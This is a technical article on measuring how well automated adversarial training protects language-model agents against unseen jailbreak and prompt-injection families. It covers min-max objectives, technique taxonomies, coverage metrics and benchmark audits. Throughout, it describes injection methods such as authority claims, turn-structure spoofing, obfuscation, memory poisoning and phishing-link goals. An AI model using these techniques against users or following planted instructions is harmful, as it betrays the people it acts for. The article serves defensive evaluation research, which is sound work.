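# Coverage guarantees for automated adversarial training against unseen attack families

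## The training loop and what a coverage guarantee would have to say

Automated adversarial training is a way to harden a machine-learning model against people who try to make it misbehave. An attacker program generates inputs designed to make the model fail, and developers retrain the model, known as the defender, to resist those inputs. They may run this loop once or many times. Early work applied the method to image classifiers. Developers of large language models now use it on chatbots and agents. Agents are language models that can call tools to search the web, read a mailbox, edit files or run code.

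Attacks in the same family use the same technique, whatever their wording or goal. An attacker program can produce a million attacks and still draw nearly all of them from two or three families. A coverage guarantee would be a claim about the families that never came up in training.

### Jailbreaks, injections and tools

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on OpenAI's automated attacker of the same name, lists rewording, fictional role-play and indirection among the usual methods. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions from someone without authority to give them. In the direct form, a user types the text into the chat to override the developer's instructions. In the indirect form, the text is in data that the model reads on the user's behalf,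 such as a web page or an email.

A defence against indirect injection has to do more than a defence against jailbreaks. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that refusal is often the right response to a jailbreak, because the user is the adversary. Under indirect injection, the user is innocent and still wants the task done. He and colleagues therefore measure how often the attack succeeds, how often the agent finishes the user's task while under attack, and how often it finishes the task when there is no attack. If they measured only attack success, an agent that did nothing would count as perfectly secure.

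Prompt injection is more dangerous when an agent has tools, because a fooled agent can then act. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) attributes the problem to tools that bring untrusted data into a system that also holds the user's data and permissions. In *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, Willison describes a common pattern in which instructions are planted for an agent that can read private data and send it out. Researchers at the security firm Forcepoint, quoted in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), rate a browser agent that can only summarise as low-risk and one that can send email, run commands or make payments as a high-impact target. The same article reports that Google's count of malicious injections on public web pages grew by 32% between November 2025 and February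 2026. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

### One round of the loop

Take a scenario that Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, use to explain their own automated attacker. A user asks an agent to summarise an article that Bob posted and send the summary to Alice. The attacker can place text on the article's web page and wants the agent to send Alice a phishing link. A round of training on this scenario, following the procedure that Wallace and colleagues set out, would go like this:

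1. The system picks the scenario: the user's task, the agent's tools, the place where the attacker may insert text, and the attacker's goal.
2. The attacker writes an attack for that place. It may try drafts on the defender and revise them before it submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks decide whether the attack is valid. An attack that breaks the rules, for instance by altering something an outsider could not reach, earns nothing.
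4. The defender runs with the attack in place.
5. The system scores both sides, the attacker on whether it reached its goal and the defender on whether it resisted and also delivered the summary.
6. A training step updates the defender and, in self-play, the attacker too, each with a reward for beating the other.

Some loops train only one side. Google DeepMind (2025) describes an automated system that probes Gemini for weaknesses. SecurityWeek quotes DeepMind's researchers as saying that they then fine-tuned Gemini on a large set of scenarios in which that system had generated effective injections.

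Steps 1 and 3 limit coverage before any training happens because they fix the threat model, which specifies what the attacker can see and change, how often it may try, and what counts as success. Wallace and colleagues let their attacker modify a single tool response or a set of unprivileged files. That is a sensible model of a real outsider, but it excludes attacks split across two emails that the agent fetches separately, so training never includes them, however capable the attacker becomes.

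The basic score is the attack success rate (ASR), and its definition depends on the threat model. He and colleagues count the share of attacked runs that reach the attacker's goal. Damianakis and Psounis count the share of scenarios in which at least one of the first *k* attempts succeeds, which cannot fall as *k* grows. The difference can be large. VentureBeat reports figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model of February 2026 since replaced by newer ones. In a constrained coding environment, 200 attempts produced no success. In a system that operates a graphical interface, without extra safeguards, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th. Readers can't calculate the second figure from the first. If the attempts were independent, at least one of the 200 would almost surely succeed, so the failures must cluster, presumably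 in the harder scenarios. The form of the conversation also matters. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested closed frontier models with single messages and with longer exchanges, and the two tests ranked the models differently.

It also matters whether the attacker responds to the defence. A static attack is fixed in advance, without reference to the defence under test, while an adaptive attack changes in response to how that defence behaves. When Google's researchers tested Gemini 2.0's defences with adaptive attacks, the attack success rate rose in 16 of 24 cases, according to SecurityWeek.

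### The objective, and what a real loop puts in its place

The standard mathematical statement of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote it for images, where an attack is a small change to the pixels. For an agent, let $x$ be a scenario from a distribution $D$, let $a$ be an attack from a set $A$, let $\theta$ stand for the defender's parameters, and let the loss $L$ be high when the attack works. The objective is then

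$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\max_{a\in A} L(\theta,x,a)\right].$$

The inner part finds the worst attack in $A$ for each scenario, and the outer part adjusts the defender to minimize the average worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues valued this form because it provides a guarantee. If the worst loss is close to zero, every loss is, so no attack in $A$ works, including attacks that nobody has thought of.

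A real loop does not compute that maximum. It runs an attacker, which returns some attack $\hat a(x)$, and trains on that. By the definition of a maximum,

$$L(\theta,x,\hat a(x)) \;\le\; \max_{a\in A} L(\theta,x,a).$$

So the training loss that developers monitor is a lower bound on the worst-case loss they care about. It can reach zero while the worst-case loss stays the same. A fall in training loss is equally consistent with a defender that has become robust and an attacker that has stopped finding successful attacks.

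Mądry and colleagues knew this and tried to show that the two sides of the inequality are close for images. Their attacker followed the gradient of the loss, the direction in which small pixel changes increase the loss most. They restarted this search from 100,000 random points for each of five example images from two standard datasets, and the final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better, but conceded that isolated, much more damaging attacks might exist.

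That argument depends on features that natural language lacks. The image attacks were confined to a small, exactly defined region (no pixel may change by more than a fixed amount), and the search could sample it evenly and move smoothly through it toward stronger attacks. Nobody has an exact definition of the set of texts that might mislead an agent. Gradient-guided search over text exists, but Wallace and colleagues note that it often needs access to the model's internals and many queries, and that its attacks transfer poorly to new models and settings. Most loops for agents instead use a language model as the attacker, and rewarding it for success pushes it to repeat whatever already works, a problem called mode collapse. When He and colleagues trained an attacker this way, its output concentrated on two templates.

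A real loop can therefore miss an attack either because the attacker failed to find it in $A$ or because $A$ never contained it. More computing power helps only with the first problem. The 2019 survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* states that adding adversarial examples to training data does not guarantee robustness against novel kinds of attack.

### What "unseen" can mean

At least four things about an attack can be new to the defender.

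- **Wording.** The technique, goal and channel stay the same and the sentences differ.
- **Task or scenario.** A familiar trick turns up while the agent is doing an unfamiliar job, say editing code instead of booking travel.
- **Technique.** The text misleads the model in a different way. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* recounts how researchers at Salt Labs sent hidden instructions to Manus, a commercial agent, which flagged them. They then disguised a harmless test program in an obscure encoding, and the agent decoded and ran it before raising the alarm. The flaw no longer exists.
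- **Channel or modality.** The attack arrives by another route, or as an image instead of text. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a demonstration by Forcepoint in which a web page planted a fake travel provider in an assistant's long-term memory, and the assistant recommended it when the user later asked for advice. A loop that scores each session when it ends would have recorded that attack as a failure.

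In the objective, a new scenario changes $D$, while a new technique or channel may lie outside $A$. New wording is the mildest case because it usually stays within the $A$ that the developers had in mind. These categories can overlap. A translated injection looks like new wording, but Damianakis and Psounis use a taxonomy that lists language switching as a separate technique.

Researchers use "unseen" and "held out" to mean several different things. He et al. mean an attack family that they kept out of training. Damianakis and Psounis apply "held out" to 21 scenarios that one of the rival attackers had not trained on, so the term describes the attacker's experience rather than the defender's. Within a single evaluation, Wallace et al. hold out the stronger half of their own attacker's output, whole datasets, the entire domain of agentic coding, and attacks by human competitors. Success against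 the stronger half of the attacker's output is some evidence about harder attacks from the same source, but very little evidence about attacks from a different source. A result on unseen attacks has no definite meaning unless the researchers state what they withheld.

### Why partial coverage flatters a defence

Suppose attacks fall into a set $C$ of families, and let $R_c$ be the defender's survival rate against family $c$: the share of scenarios in which it holds out against a best-effort attacker who uses only that family. One working family is enough for a real attacker, so the relevant number is the lowest survival rate. An evaluation that tests only some of the families, a subset $S$, takes its minimum over fewer numbers. Damianakis and Psounis write the consequence as

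$$\min_{c\in S} R_c \;\ge\; \min_{c\in C} R_c.$$

The error always makes the defender look more robust than it is. Suppose three attack families have survival rates of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.36. An evaluator who tests only the first two reports a worst case of 0.80, but the true worst case is 0.36. Testing the same two families on ten times as many scenarios would only make the 0.80 estimate more precise.

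Even 0.36 is a best case if the attacker can try each family in turn, because the defender must then survive all three in the same scenario. Based on the three rates alone, the probability of that is between 0.06 and 0.36, depending on how much the failures overlap. If the failures were independent, it would be about 0.26.

Damianakis and Psounis report results from Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash. The model withstood an adaptive attacker with 150 attempts per scenario in 60% of scenarios. When the testers confined the attacker to one technique, which forges the turn structure of a conversation, that figure fell to 36%. The unconfined attacker's description suggests that it could use this technique too. If so, it did not exploit the technique fully. Including an attack family in the threat model therefore does not guarantee that the search has covered it.

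### Three forms a guarantee can take

The strongest coverage guarantee is that no attack in a set $A$ works. The min-max objective would provide this guarantee if it could be solved and the solution checked. A certificate has the same form, since it is a mathematical proof that no attack within a defined set changes the model's output. The guarantee holds however clever or persistent the attacker is, but it doesn't cover attacks outside $A$. For language, a set simple enough to reason about, such as all texts within a few character changes of a given one, excludes most of the ways a person would rephrase a request.

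A weaker guarantee is that attacks drawn from a stated source $Q$ succeed with probability at most $\varepsilon$. This requires a source to sample from but no exact description of the attack space, and it allows rare failures. The loop comes closest to supplying this kind of evidence, with its own attacker as $Q$. But real adversaries do not draw from $Q$, and the loop's attacker is the only source the defender has trained against. The bound also weakens with repeated attempts. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces attack success rates against that model of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. If 0.2% were a proven upper bound for each draw, then without assumptions about how the draws relate, the bound for *k* draws would be *k* times as high. From 500 draws on, it would be at least 100% and so provide no guarantee.

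The third form of guarantee is that testers tried every entry on a list. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports zero successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios, which supports a claim of this sort. If someone had drawn those scenarios at random from a stated source, zero successes would put the success rate for that source below about 2.3% with 95% confidence. Without random sampling, the result covers only the 129 scenarios under the attacks the testers used.

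A list is easy to audit and extend, which makes it useful for finding gaps, but it leaves out whatever its compilers did not think of. A failed attack using one of its entries also does not show that the entry is harmless. Damianakis and Psounis ran their attacker through all 132 entries of a technique list against one open-weight model, and 54 of them appeared in none of its recorded successes. Their search stopped at the first success in each scenario, so it may have ended before trying some entries that would have worked. Three broader techniques (fragmentation, rewording and emotional appeal) never succeeded for their attacker but did succeed for a rival attacker against the same model.

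## How coverage of the attack space is measured

Researchers measure coverage by choosing a unit and counting how many of those units an attacker has reached. The unit may be a technique on a list, a cell in a grid, a primitive learned from past attacks, a distance between texts or a neuron inside the model. The same attacker's coverage can be high or low depending on the unit, so a coverage figure means little unless the reader knows which unit was used.

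### Filling a grid

Measuring coverage by counting filled grid cells goes back to Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method for generating jailbreaks. It builds a grid of risk categories and attack styles, then searches for an attack for every cell. Damianakis and Psounis name it as the precedent for the metric they use with AutoPI, their automated attacker. Grids are easy to read, but the number of full cells depends on both axes, so a ten-by-ten grid can have fifty full cells with only five of its ten attack styles represented.

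ASPIRE, a 2026 red-teaming engine for agents, measures coverage by counting combinations of a consequence, an injection method and an environment. A combination counts as covered once a single test succeeds. Damianakis and Psounis report that an ASPIRE search that only exploited what already worked had an attack success rate of 45.5% and found 24 unique vulnerabilities, while a search that only explored had a rate of 40.0% and found 81.

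In ASPIRE's tests, three defences removed between 7.3% and 18.8% of the unique vulnerabilities, but none of them reduced the number of injection methods that worked. Counting combinations would therefore show progress that counting methods would not. The count of methods matters more for a claim about unseen attack families.

### A list of techniques

In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) present PIAtlas, a taxonomy that sorts prompt injections by how the injected text is built, regardless of the attacker's goal, how the text arrives or how the attacker found it.

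The taxonomy starts from a simplified account of what a model does with an instruction it finds in its context, rather than from a grouping of known attacks. In this account, the model makes six decisions: it reads the text, attributes it to a source, ranks it against its other instructions, weighs the reasons to comply, judges the request within a situation, and chooses a form of response. Each decision depends on one part of the text, which an attacker can change while keeping the request the same. Each decision therefore gives one class of attack, and the six classes divide into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques.

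| Class | What the attacker changes | Benchmark templates | Contest templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | the instruction itself | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | where the text seems to come from | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | how legible the text is to inspection | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | the reason to comply | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | the world or role in which the model judges the request | 14% | 4% |
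| Output coercion | the form of the response | 8% | 12% |

The two right-hand columns give the share of attack templates that contain each class, and a template can contain several classes. The benchmark column covers 4,663 templates from thirteen public benchmarks. The contest column covers a sample of 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could revise their attempts against its defences. Obfuscation is rare in the benchmarks and common in the contest, so a defence that does well on the benchmarks has been tested against little of what these contestants tried. The contest column shows what people attempted but is weak evidence of what worked, because only about 2% of the distinct competition submissions in the wider collection reached their goal.

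AutoPI uses this taxonomy, with one sub-technique added, both to generate attacks and to score them. Let $U$ be the list of entries at some level of the taxonomy, $S$ the set of an attacker's successful injections and $\ell(a)$ the entries that labellers find in injection $a$. Technique coverage is then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(S)=\frac{\left|\bigcup_{a\in S}\ell(a)\right|}{|U|}.$$

An entry is covered once a single attempt succeeds, and failed attempts don't count toward coverage. For a developer, coverage is therefore a count of known weaknesses.

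Damianakis and Psounis tested AutoPI on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agents that handle banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. The target was Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model. AutoPI's successful attacks covered 31 of the 34 techniques, while those of the three other attackers covered 22, 21 and 21. One of these, Climbing the Hill, trains its attacker by reinforcement learning against increasingly robust targets. It broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI, but over 99% of its successful attacks contained a claim of authority.

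### When success rate and coverage disagree

The clearest case of disagreement is between two ways of running AutoPI. One repeatedly rewrites a hand-written injection that ships with AgentDojo. The other tries that same injection once, then tries each of the 132 sub-techniques and reworks each failure three times, for up to $1 + 132 \times 4 = 529$ attempts per scenario. With 529 attempts each, they compare as follows.

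| | Rewriting one injection | Sweeping the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios broken | 67.0% | 42.9% |
| Techniques among the successes | 20 of 34 | 31 of 34 |
| Technique coverage | 59% | 91% |

The rewriter's ASR is 24 percentage points higher than the sweep's, but the sweep's coverage is 32 points higher. Which attacker a developer should prefer depends on what the attacks are for.

The rewriter makes the agent look easier to break than the sweep does, but its narrow range is a problem if the output is used as training data. The original injection used five techniques, and 99% of the rewriter's successes still contained at least one of them, so a defender trained on that output could score well by learning to recognise just those five. A longer run would not obviously help, since all 20 of the rewriter's techniques had appeared by the hundredth attempt. The sweep had found 24 techniques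 by then and went on to find seven more.

Because AutoPI stops at its first success in each scenario, the order in which it tries attacks also affects the count. Damianakis and Psounis put obfuscation near the end of the sweep, so its share of the successes is probably too low.

### How far to trust the count

A larger collection of successes is more likely to contain a rare technique, so Damianakis and Psounis drew random samples of 98 successes from each attacker and averaged the number of techniques per sample. AutoPI's sweep averaged 22.9 techniques, against 20.4 for PIMiner, a rival that builds a library of strategies, and 16.5 for Climbing the Hill. With equal samples, AutoPI's lead over PIMiner fell from nine techniques to 2.5. On the scenarios that AgentDojo's own injection does not break, the lead was wider, at 26.0 against 20.8.

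The shrinkage suggests that many of AutoPI's extra techniques turned up in only a few successes each, and labelling errors matter most for those techniques. Three separate runs of Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each successful text without knowing which attacker had produced it. Each run had to quote the words that justified a label, and a label counted if two of the three runs gave it. In a test on 64 texts, a single run had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.87 for sub-techniques, and an F1 score (which combines the two) of 0.89 for techniques and 0.95 for classes.

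The reference labels for that test came from pilot runs of the model, and one of the researchers settled the 120 labels on which the runs disagreed. If all the runs made the same mistake, the reference would include it as a correct answer.

False labels distort coverage more than they distort an average, because a single one is enough to mark a technique as covered. Suppose that, even after the vote, each text has a 0.5% chance of being wrongly labelled with a particular technique. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false label among 400 successes is $1 - 0.995^{400}$, or about 87%. Nobody has measured that rate, and it may not hold for any actual technique, but the example shows why a human needs to read the texts when only one or two of them support a technique's coverage. False labels inflate coverage more for attackers with many successes, so they probably favoured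 Climbing the Hill over AutoPI.

The provider's safety filter blocked 5.2% of the labelling calls, and Damianakis and Psounis dropped the texts left with fewer than two labellers. This removed 10% of PIMiner's broken scenarios and 5% of Climbing the Hill's. Unlike the previous error, this one can only have lowered their coverage.

Labelling the finished text is still a better way to measure coverage than relying on the instructions given to the attacker. When AutoPI's sweep prompted its language model to use a given sub-technique, only 73% of the successful lines contained it. A developer who measures coverage from the instructions will therefore overstate it.

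Technique coverage is harder to inflate than measures based on wording, since changing capital letters or adding an irrelevant opening does not add a technique. But an attacker can combine several techniques in one text and receive credit for all of them, including any that didn't help the attack succeed. Something similar happened on IPI Arena, a benchmark with 41 scenarios, where PIMiner's successful injections used about five techniques each and AutoPI's used fewer than two. In samples of eight successes, PIMiner averaged 16.9 techniques and AutoPI 8.8, whereas AutoPI ranked higher on AgentDojo. Identifying which techniques contributed would require removing them one at a time and rerunning the attack.

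### Coverage against a robust model

Coverage becomes less informative as the target improves. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a hosted model from Anthropic, AutoPI's sweep broke 6 of 97 scenarios, and AgentDojo's stock injection alone broke 4 of them. Because there were so few successes, Damianakis and Psounis counted a label only when all three runs agreed.

The sweep then covered five classes and nine techniques, while Climbing the Hill covered four classes and seven techniques. PIMiner covered two classes and AutoDojo covered one. The paper's headline claim of 25% to 400% higher class coverage compares the sweep's five classes with Climbing the Hill's four and AutoDojo's one. One or two more successes for any of the other three could change the ranking.

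Low coverage of this kind can result from a well-trained defender or a weak attacker, and developers can't tell which from successes alone. They also need evidence that the attacker made a competent attempt with each technique. They might get it by showing that the same attacker succeeds with that technique against a weaker model. The tests on Qwen3.6-35B provide some of this evidence for AutoPI.

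PIAtlas does not measure novelty in how an attack is delivered, even when the attack succeeds. An attack that arrives through an assistant's memory or across several messages scores the same as one in a single web page. This is a serious omission for agents. Damianakis and Psounis examined thirteen publicly disclosed incidents and found that many relied on how the instruction was delivered, including how its text was displayed, while the instruction itself was plain.

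The other omission is combinations of techniques. The median benchmark template in PIAtlas combines three techniques, but AutoPI's sweep specifies only one sub-technique at a time. There are 8,646 pairs of sub-techniques, 374,660 triples and over six billion sets of six, so an attacker could cover the whole list and still have deliberately tried almost none of these combinations.

### Auditing the benchmarks

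Coverage can also describe a collection of tests, whether or not its attacks succeed. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, used a language model to extract attacks from 932 papers. They merged 6,366 mentions into 2,521 distinct attacks, arranged them in a taxonomy with 507 end points, or leaves, and sorted the leaves into a grid of 24 cells.

The four rows are the attacker's goals: getting past safety training, hijacking tools, extracting information and disrupting the service. The six columns are the layers of defence that an attack gets around, such as the priority among instructions or the boundary between trusted and outside data.

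Iyer and colleagues placed three benchmarks on this grid by reading their documentation. HarmBench, a benchmark of jailbreaks, occupies four cells, two of them only partly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test agents against indirect injection, occupy two. Together, the three benchmarks occupy 6 of 24 cells, or 25%. Iyer and colleagues state that the three have no cells in common, but in their tables InjecAgent and AgentDojo occupy the same two, and only HarmBench shares no cells with the others. Three further jailbreak benchmarks added no new cells.

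The 25% figure depends heavily on giving every cell equal weight. If every leaf counts equally instead, the covered cells contain about 80% of the taxonomy, because researchers have published most about the areas that benchmarks already test. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells because they consider the number of papers about a threat a poor guide to its importance. That is reasonable, but treating all cells as equal is also a guess about importance. One of the empty columns covers attacks on a model's internals, and several of these require access to the model's weights, so a developer whose agent runs behind an interface may have good reason to leave that column for later.

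The empty row for service disruption is harder to excuse. Iyer and colleagues cite an attack that made reasoning models generate up to 46 times as many tokens while their answers stayed correct. None of the six benchmarks would detect it, because they all judge only the content of the model's output. To close this gap, the benchmarks would have to measure cost and delay, not just include more attacks.

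A cell that counts as covered can still contain little variety in how attacks are constructed. InjecAgent's 1,054 test cases combine 62 attacker cases with 17 user cases, so they vary in goals and tasks. When Damianakis and Psounis labelled its templates by construction, only two of PIAtlas's six classes had a share of at least 5%. AgentDojo had four, so it covers 67% of PIAtlas's classes but 8% of the other scheme.

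The leaves also vary in breadth. Sixty are catch-alls that each contain at least ten distinct techniques, and the largest, for adversarial changes to images, contains 126 attacks. A benchmark counts as covering a cell at least partially if it includes just one attack from it. Classification is also somewhat imprecise, since two experts who independently sorted 115 attacks agreed on the cell for 86.1% of them. This imprecision affects the attack counts in the grid more than the audit, because people placed the benchmarks by hand.

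### Learning the list from past attacks

A fixed taxonomy doesn't include new kinds of attack until someone revises it. Strategy dictionaries avoid some of that delay because their entries are learned from existing attacks. He et al. use one to reward their automated attacker for variety, building on earlier work that used dictionaries to analyse jailbreaks. They reason that new attacks often reuse and recombine old strategies, so a modest set of primitives might describe many attacks.

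The mathematical tool is sparse coding. In its usual form, someone first turns a description of each past attack into a vector $x_i$. The algorithm then looks for a dictionary $D$, whose columns are the primitives, and for weights $z_i$ that rebuild each vector from only a few columns:

$$\min_{D,\,z_1,\dots,z_n}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\lVert x_i-Dz_i\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z_i\rVert_1\right).$$

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction. The $\lambda$ term penalises using many primitives at once and pushes most weights to zero. The columns also need a fixed maximum length, since otherwise the algorithm could shrink the weights by enlarging the columns.

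A new attack $x$ arrives, and the algorithm finds the best sparse weights $z$ with the dictionary held fixed. A simple explainability score is the share of the vector that the dictionary accounts for:

$$E(x)=1-\frac{\lVert x-Dz\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x\rVert_2^2}.$$

Suppose a dictionary has two orthogonal primitives, one for claims of authority and one for forged tool output, and the small shrinkage from the sparsity penalty can be ignored. An attack with components of 0.6 and 0.8 along these two directions scores 1, because the dictionary explains it completely. An attack with 0.6 along the authority direction and 0.8 along a direction that the dictionary lacks scores $0.6^2 = 0.36$, and the remaining 0.64 measures its novelty.

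He et al. keep a rolling dictionary of earlier attacks and reward reformulations that those attacks do not already explain. A trick should earn less once the dictionary includes it, which discourages collapse onto a few templates. They then train a defender on the successful attacks.

Unlike technique coverage, the score can flag an attack that fits no existing entry. However, it still depends on how someone described the attack. If the description leaves out the feature that made the attack work, the vector will not contain it, and the dictionary will appear to explain the attack fully. A meaningless string, on the other hand, may be hard to reconstruct and so look highly original. This is a reason to reward novelty together with success, as He and colleagues do.

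A defender can also still be vulnerable when the explainability score is high, because an attack may combine two familiar primitives in a way that is new to the model. Experiments with held-out families test more directly whether training on known primitives protects against new combinations.

### Distance between texts

Most earlier attempts to reward variety did not use strategies. Curiosity-driven red teaming, a reinforcement-learning method from 2024, rewards an attacker for prompts that differ from its earlier ones. Damianakis and Psounis place it among the methods that measure diversity by comparing tokens or embeddings. An embedding is a vector that a language model assigns to a text, and texts with similar content tend to have embeddings that are close together.

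For $k$ attacks with embeddings $x_1,\dots,x_k$ of length one, the simplest measure is the average cosine distance over all pairs:

$$\bar d=\binom{k}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-x_i^{\top}x_j\right).$$

The Vendi score turns the same comparisons into an effective number of distinct items. Form the $k\times k$ matrix of similarities $x_i^{\top}x_j$, divide it by $k$ and take its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. Then

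$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big).$$

If all the texts are identical, the only nonzero eigenvalue is 1 and the score is 1. If all $k$ embeddings are at right angles to each other, every eigenvalue is $1/k$ and the score is $k$.

These measures need no list of techniques, so they are a useful check on a taxonomy. AutoPI generates its attacks from PIAtlas and its coverage is scored against PIAtlas too, so a high score might partly reflect the shared taxonomy. Damianakis and Psounis therefore masked the attackers' goals and compared the embeddings. Over all scenarios, AutoPI's sweep and PIMiner had the same Vendi score of 9.7 with one embedding model, and PIMiner scored clearly higher with another. On the scenarios that the stock injection does not break, AutoPI scored higher with both models. These results give some support to the claim that AutoPI's attacks are more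 varied, but much less than the counts of 31 techniques against 22 would suggest.

Attackers can also inflate distance measures without finding new kinds of attack. Damianakis and Psounis cite *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, a 2025 paper on training attackers by reinforcement learning, for the finding that attackers do this by changing case and adding irrelevant prefixes. An attacker rewarded for distance can reuse one working trick with different surface changes each time, which raises the diversity score while the defender still sees only one attack family.

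Ordinary differences in style can distort the score even when nobody is gaming it. For PIAtlas, Damianakis and Psounis removed the requests from their benchmark templates and clustered the remaining text. They instructed the embedding model to represent how each text was built and ignore its topic. The instruction improved the match between clusters and techniques to about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

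Two templates that used the same techniques fell into the same cluster 98% of the time when they came from the same benchmark, but only 0.3% of the time when they came from different benchmarks. The rate for random pairs was 15%. The embeddings mostly reflected each benchmark's writing style, so a developer relying on these distances could easily mistake a familiar technique written in a new style for a new family of attack.

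### Neurons as the unit

Software testers often report the share of a program's lines that their tests have run. Neuron coverage applies the same idea to neural networks. Testers choose an activation threshold, count a neuron as covered if at least one test input pushes it above that threshold, and report the share of neurons covered. The denominator is exact because a network has a known number of neurons, and testers don't need a list of attacks.

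The analogy is weak, however. A bug in a line of code cannot appear until the line runs, whereas a network's behaviour depends on many neurons acting together. If one input activates only the first neuron in a two-neuron model and another activates only the second, coverage is 100%, but no test has activated both at once. A network with $n$ neurons could have up to $2^n$ patterns of activity, yet a single input that activates every neuron would give full coverage.

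For a language model, a few long, varied but harmless documents might cover more neurons than a hundred attacks. Two attacks that use the same technique on different subjects might also activate different neurons and so look like different families. The result can also depend on the threshold for counting a neuron as active, and outsiders can't compute coverage without access to the model's internals. Activity patterns may still help detect particular attacks, but that is different from counting the families in a test set.

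### The people who wrote the list

AutoPI missed three of the 34 techniques on Qwen3.6-35B, but each of those three worked for at least one of the other attackers, so the four attackers together achieved full technique coverage. This result does not measure the model's vulnerability to techniques outside the list.

If Damianakis and Psounis added two entries that none of the attackers had used, the combined figure would fall from 100% to 94% (34 out of 36), even though the attacks and the model had not changed. They accept that the list is provisional and call their six classes a heuristic. As evidence that six are enough for now, they compared PIAtlas with 44 earlier schemes and found no category that required a seventh class. Of the 1,488 categories, 779 fitted at least one of the six classes, and the other 709 described something else, such as delivery.

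That comparison is useful, but it checks one human list against 44 others. PIAtlas's rules also make a seventh class hard to notice. An injection that passes no other test goes into instruction manipulation by default, so one that worked in an unrecognised way would probably be put there too. A proposed class must also recur in at least three independent public sources or incidents before it can enter the taxonomy. This is a sensible way to keep the classification tidy, but it means a new mechanism may be in use for some time before the denominator includes it.

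Iyer and colleagues tried to anticipate future attacks by adding 106 leaves for attacks that none of their taxonomy's 932 source papers mentioned, based on security literature and their own reasoning about threats. Their grid still has no leaf in the cell for extracting information through indirect injection, even though InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test attacks that the same paper assigns to that cell. Since the taxonomy has no entry for something that two well-known benchmarks already test, the absence of less familiar attacks from it is weak evidence that they don't exist.

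Dictionaries and embedding distances don't start from a fixed list of attacks. They can indicate that an attack differs from earlier ones, but not how many different attacks remain, so they can't be used to calculate what fraction of the attack space has been covered. Statistical methods from fuzzing can be used to estimate how many remain, but any such estimate requires assumptions about how attacks are sampled.

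## Experiments that withhold attack families from image classifiers and chat models

A taxonomy can show which attack families are missing from a training set. To measure how much the omission matters, researchers train a defender on some families and test it on the ones they withheld.

The design works best with three defenders. Let $R_h(T)$ be the survival rate against family $h$ of a defender trained on a set $T$ of families that doesn't include $h$. Let $R_h(\varnothing)$ be the rate for the same model before hardening, and $R_h(T\cup\{h\})$ the rate for a defender that trained on $h$ as well. The share of the available gain that transferred is then

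$$\tau_h=\frac{R_h(T)-R_h(\varnothing)}{R_h(T\cup\{h\})-R_h(\varnothing)}.$$

A value near 1 means that withholding the family barely weakened the defense against it, and a value near 0 means that training on the other families barely helped against it. The comparison needs the unhardened model because resistance the model had before adversarial training could otherwise be mistaken for transfer. It also needs the defender trained on $h$ to distinguish failed transfer from a family that is hard to resist even after training on it.

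### What transferred between image attacks

Researchers ran these experiments on image classifiers first. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 classifiers against eight kinds of attack. They recommended reserving six of the eight for testing: warping, compression artefacts, artificial fog, artificial snow, patterned noise, and pixel changes under a limit that defenders seldom train on. Their score for a model $M$ against an attack $A$ adds up its accuracy at six attack strengths $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_6$ and divides by the best accuracy that training on $A$ itself achieved:

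$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

A score of 100 means that the model does as well against an attack as if it had trained on that attack. An ordinary classifier averaged 14.0 over the six test attacks. Training against pixel changes with a limit on their total size (the $L_2$ attack) raised the average to 50.7, about half of what direct training could achieve. This training helped considerably even against distortions as different as warping and snow, but not against fog.

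Strengthening the training attack could lower average robustness. Kang and colleagues also trained classifiers against an attack that limits the change to each pixel (the $L_\infty$ attack). When they made the training attack four times as strong, the score against that attack rose from 72.1 to 89.1, but the average over the six test attacks fell from 42.3 to 37.5. Testing only against the training attack would have missed this decline. Training on the $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks together raised the average to 50.9, 0.2 points higher than training on $L_2$ alone, and took twice the computing power. The two attacks are similar, which may be why adding the second helped so little.

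In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) tried to train a classifier against every image change that a person would not notice, instead of adding more attacks to a list. No formula describes that set of changes, so they approximated it with a neural network. They counted two images as close if they produced similar activations, which are the numbers the network computes internally. Their attack algorithm searched for the most damaging image within a fixed distance of the original by this measure, and the classifier trained on the images it found.

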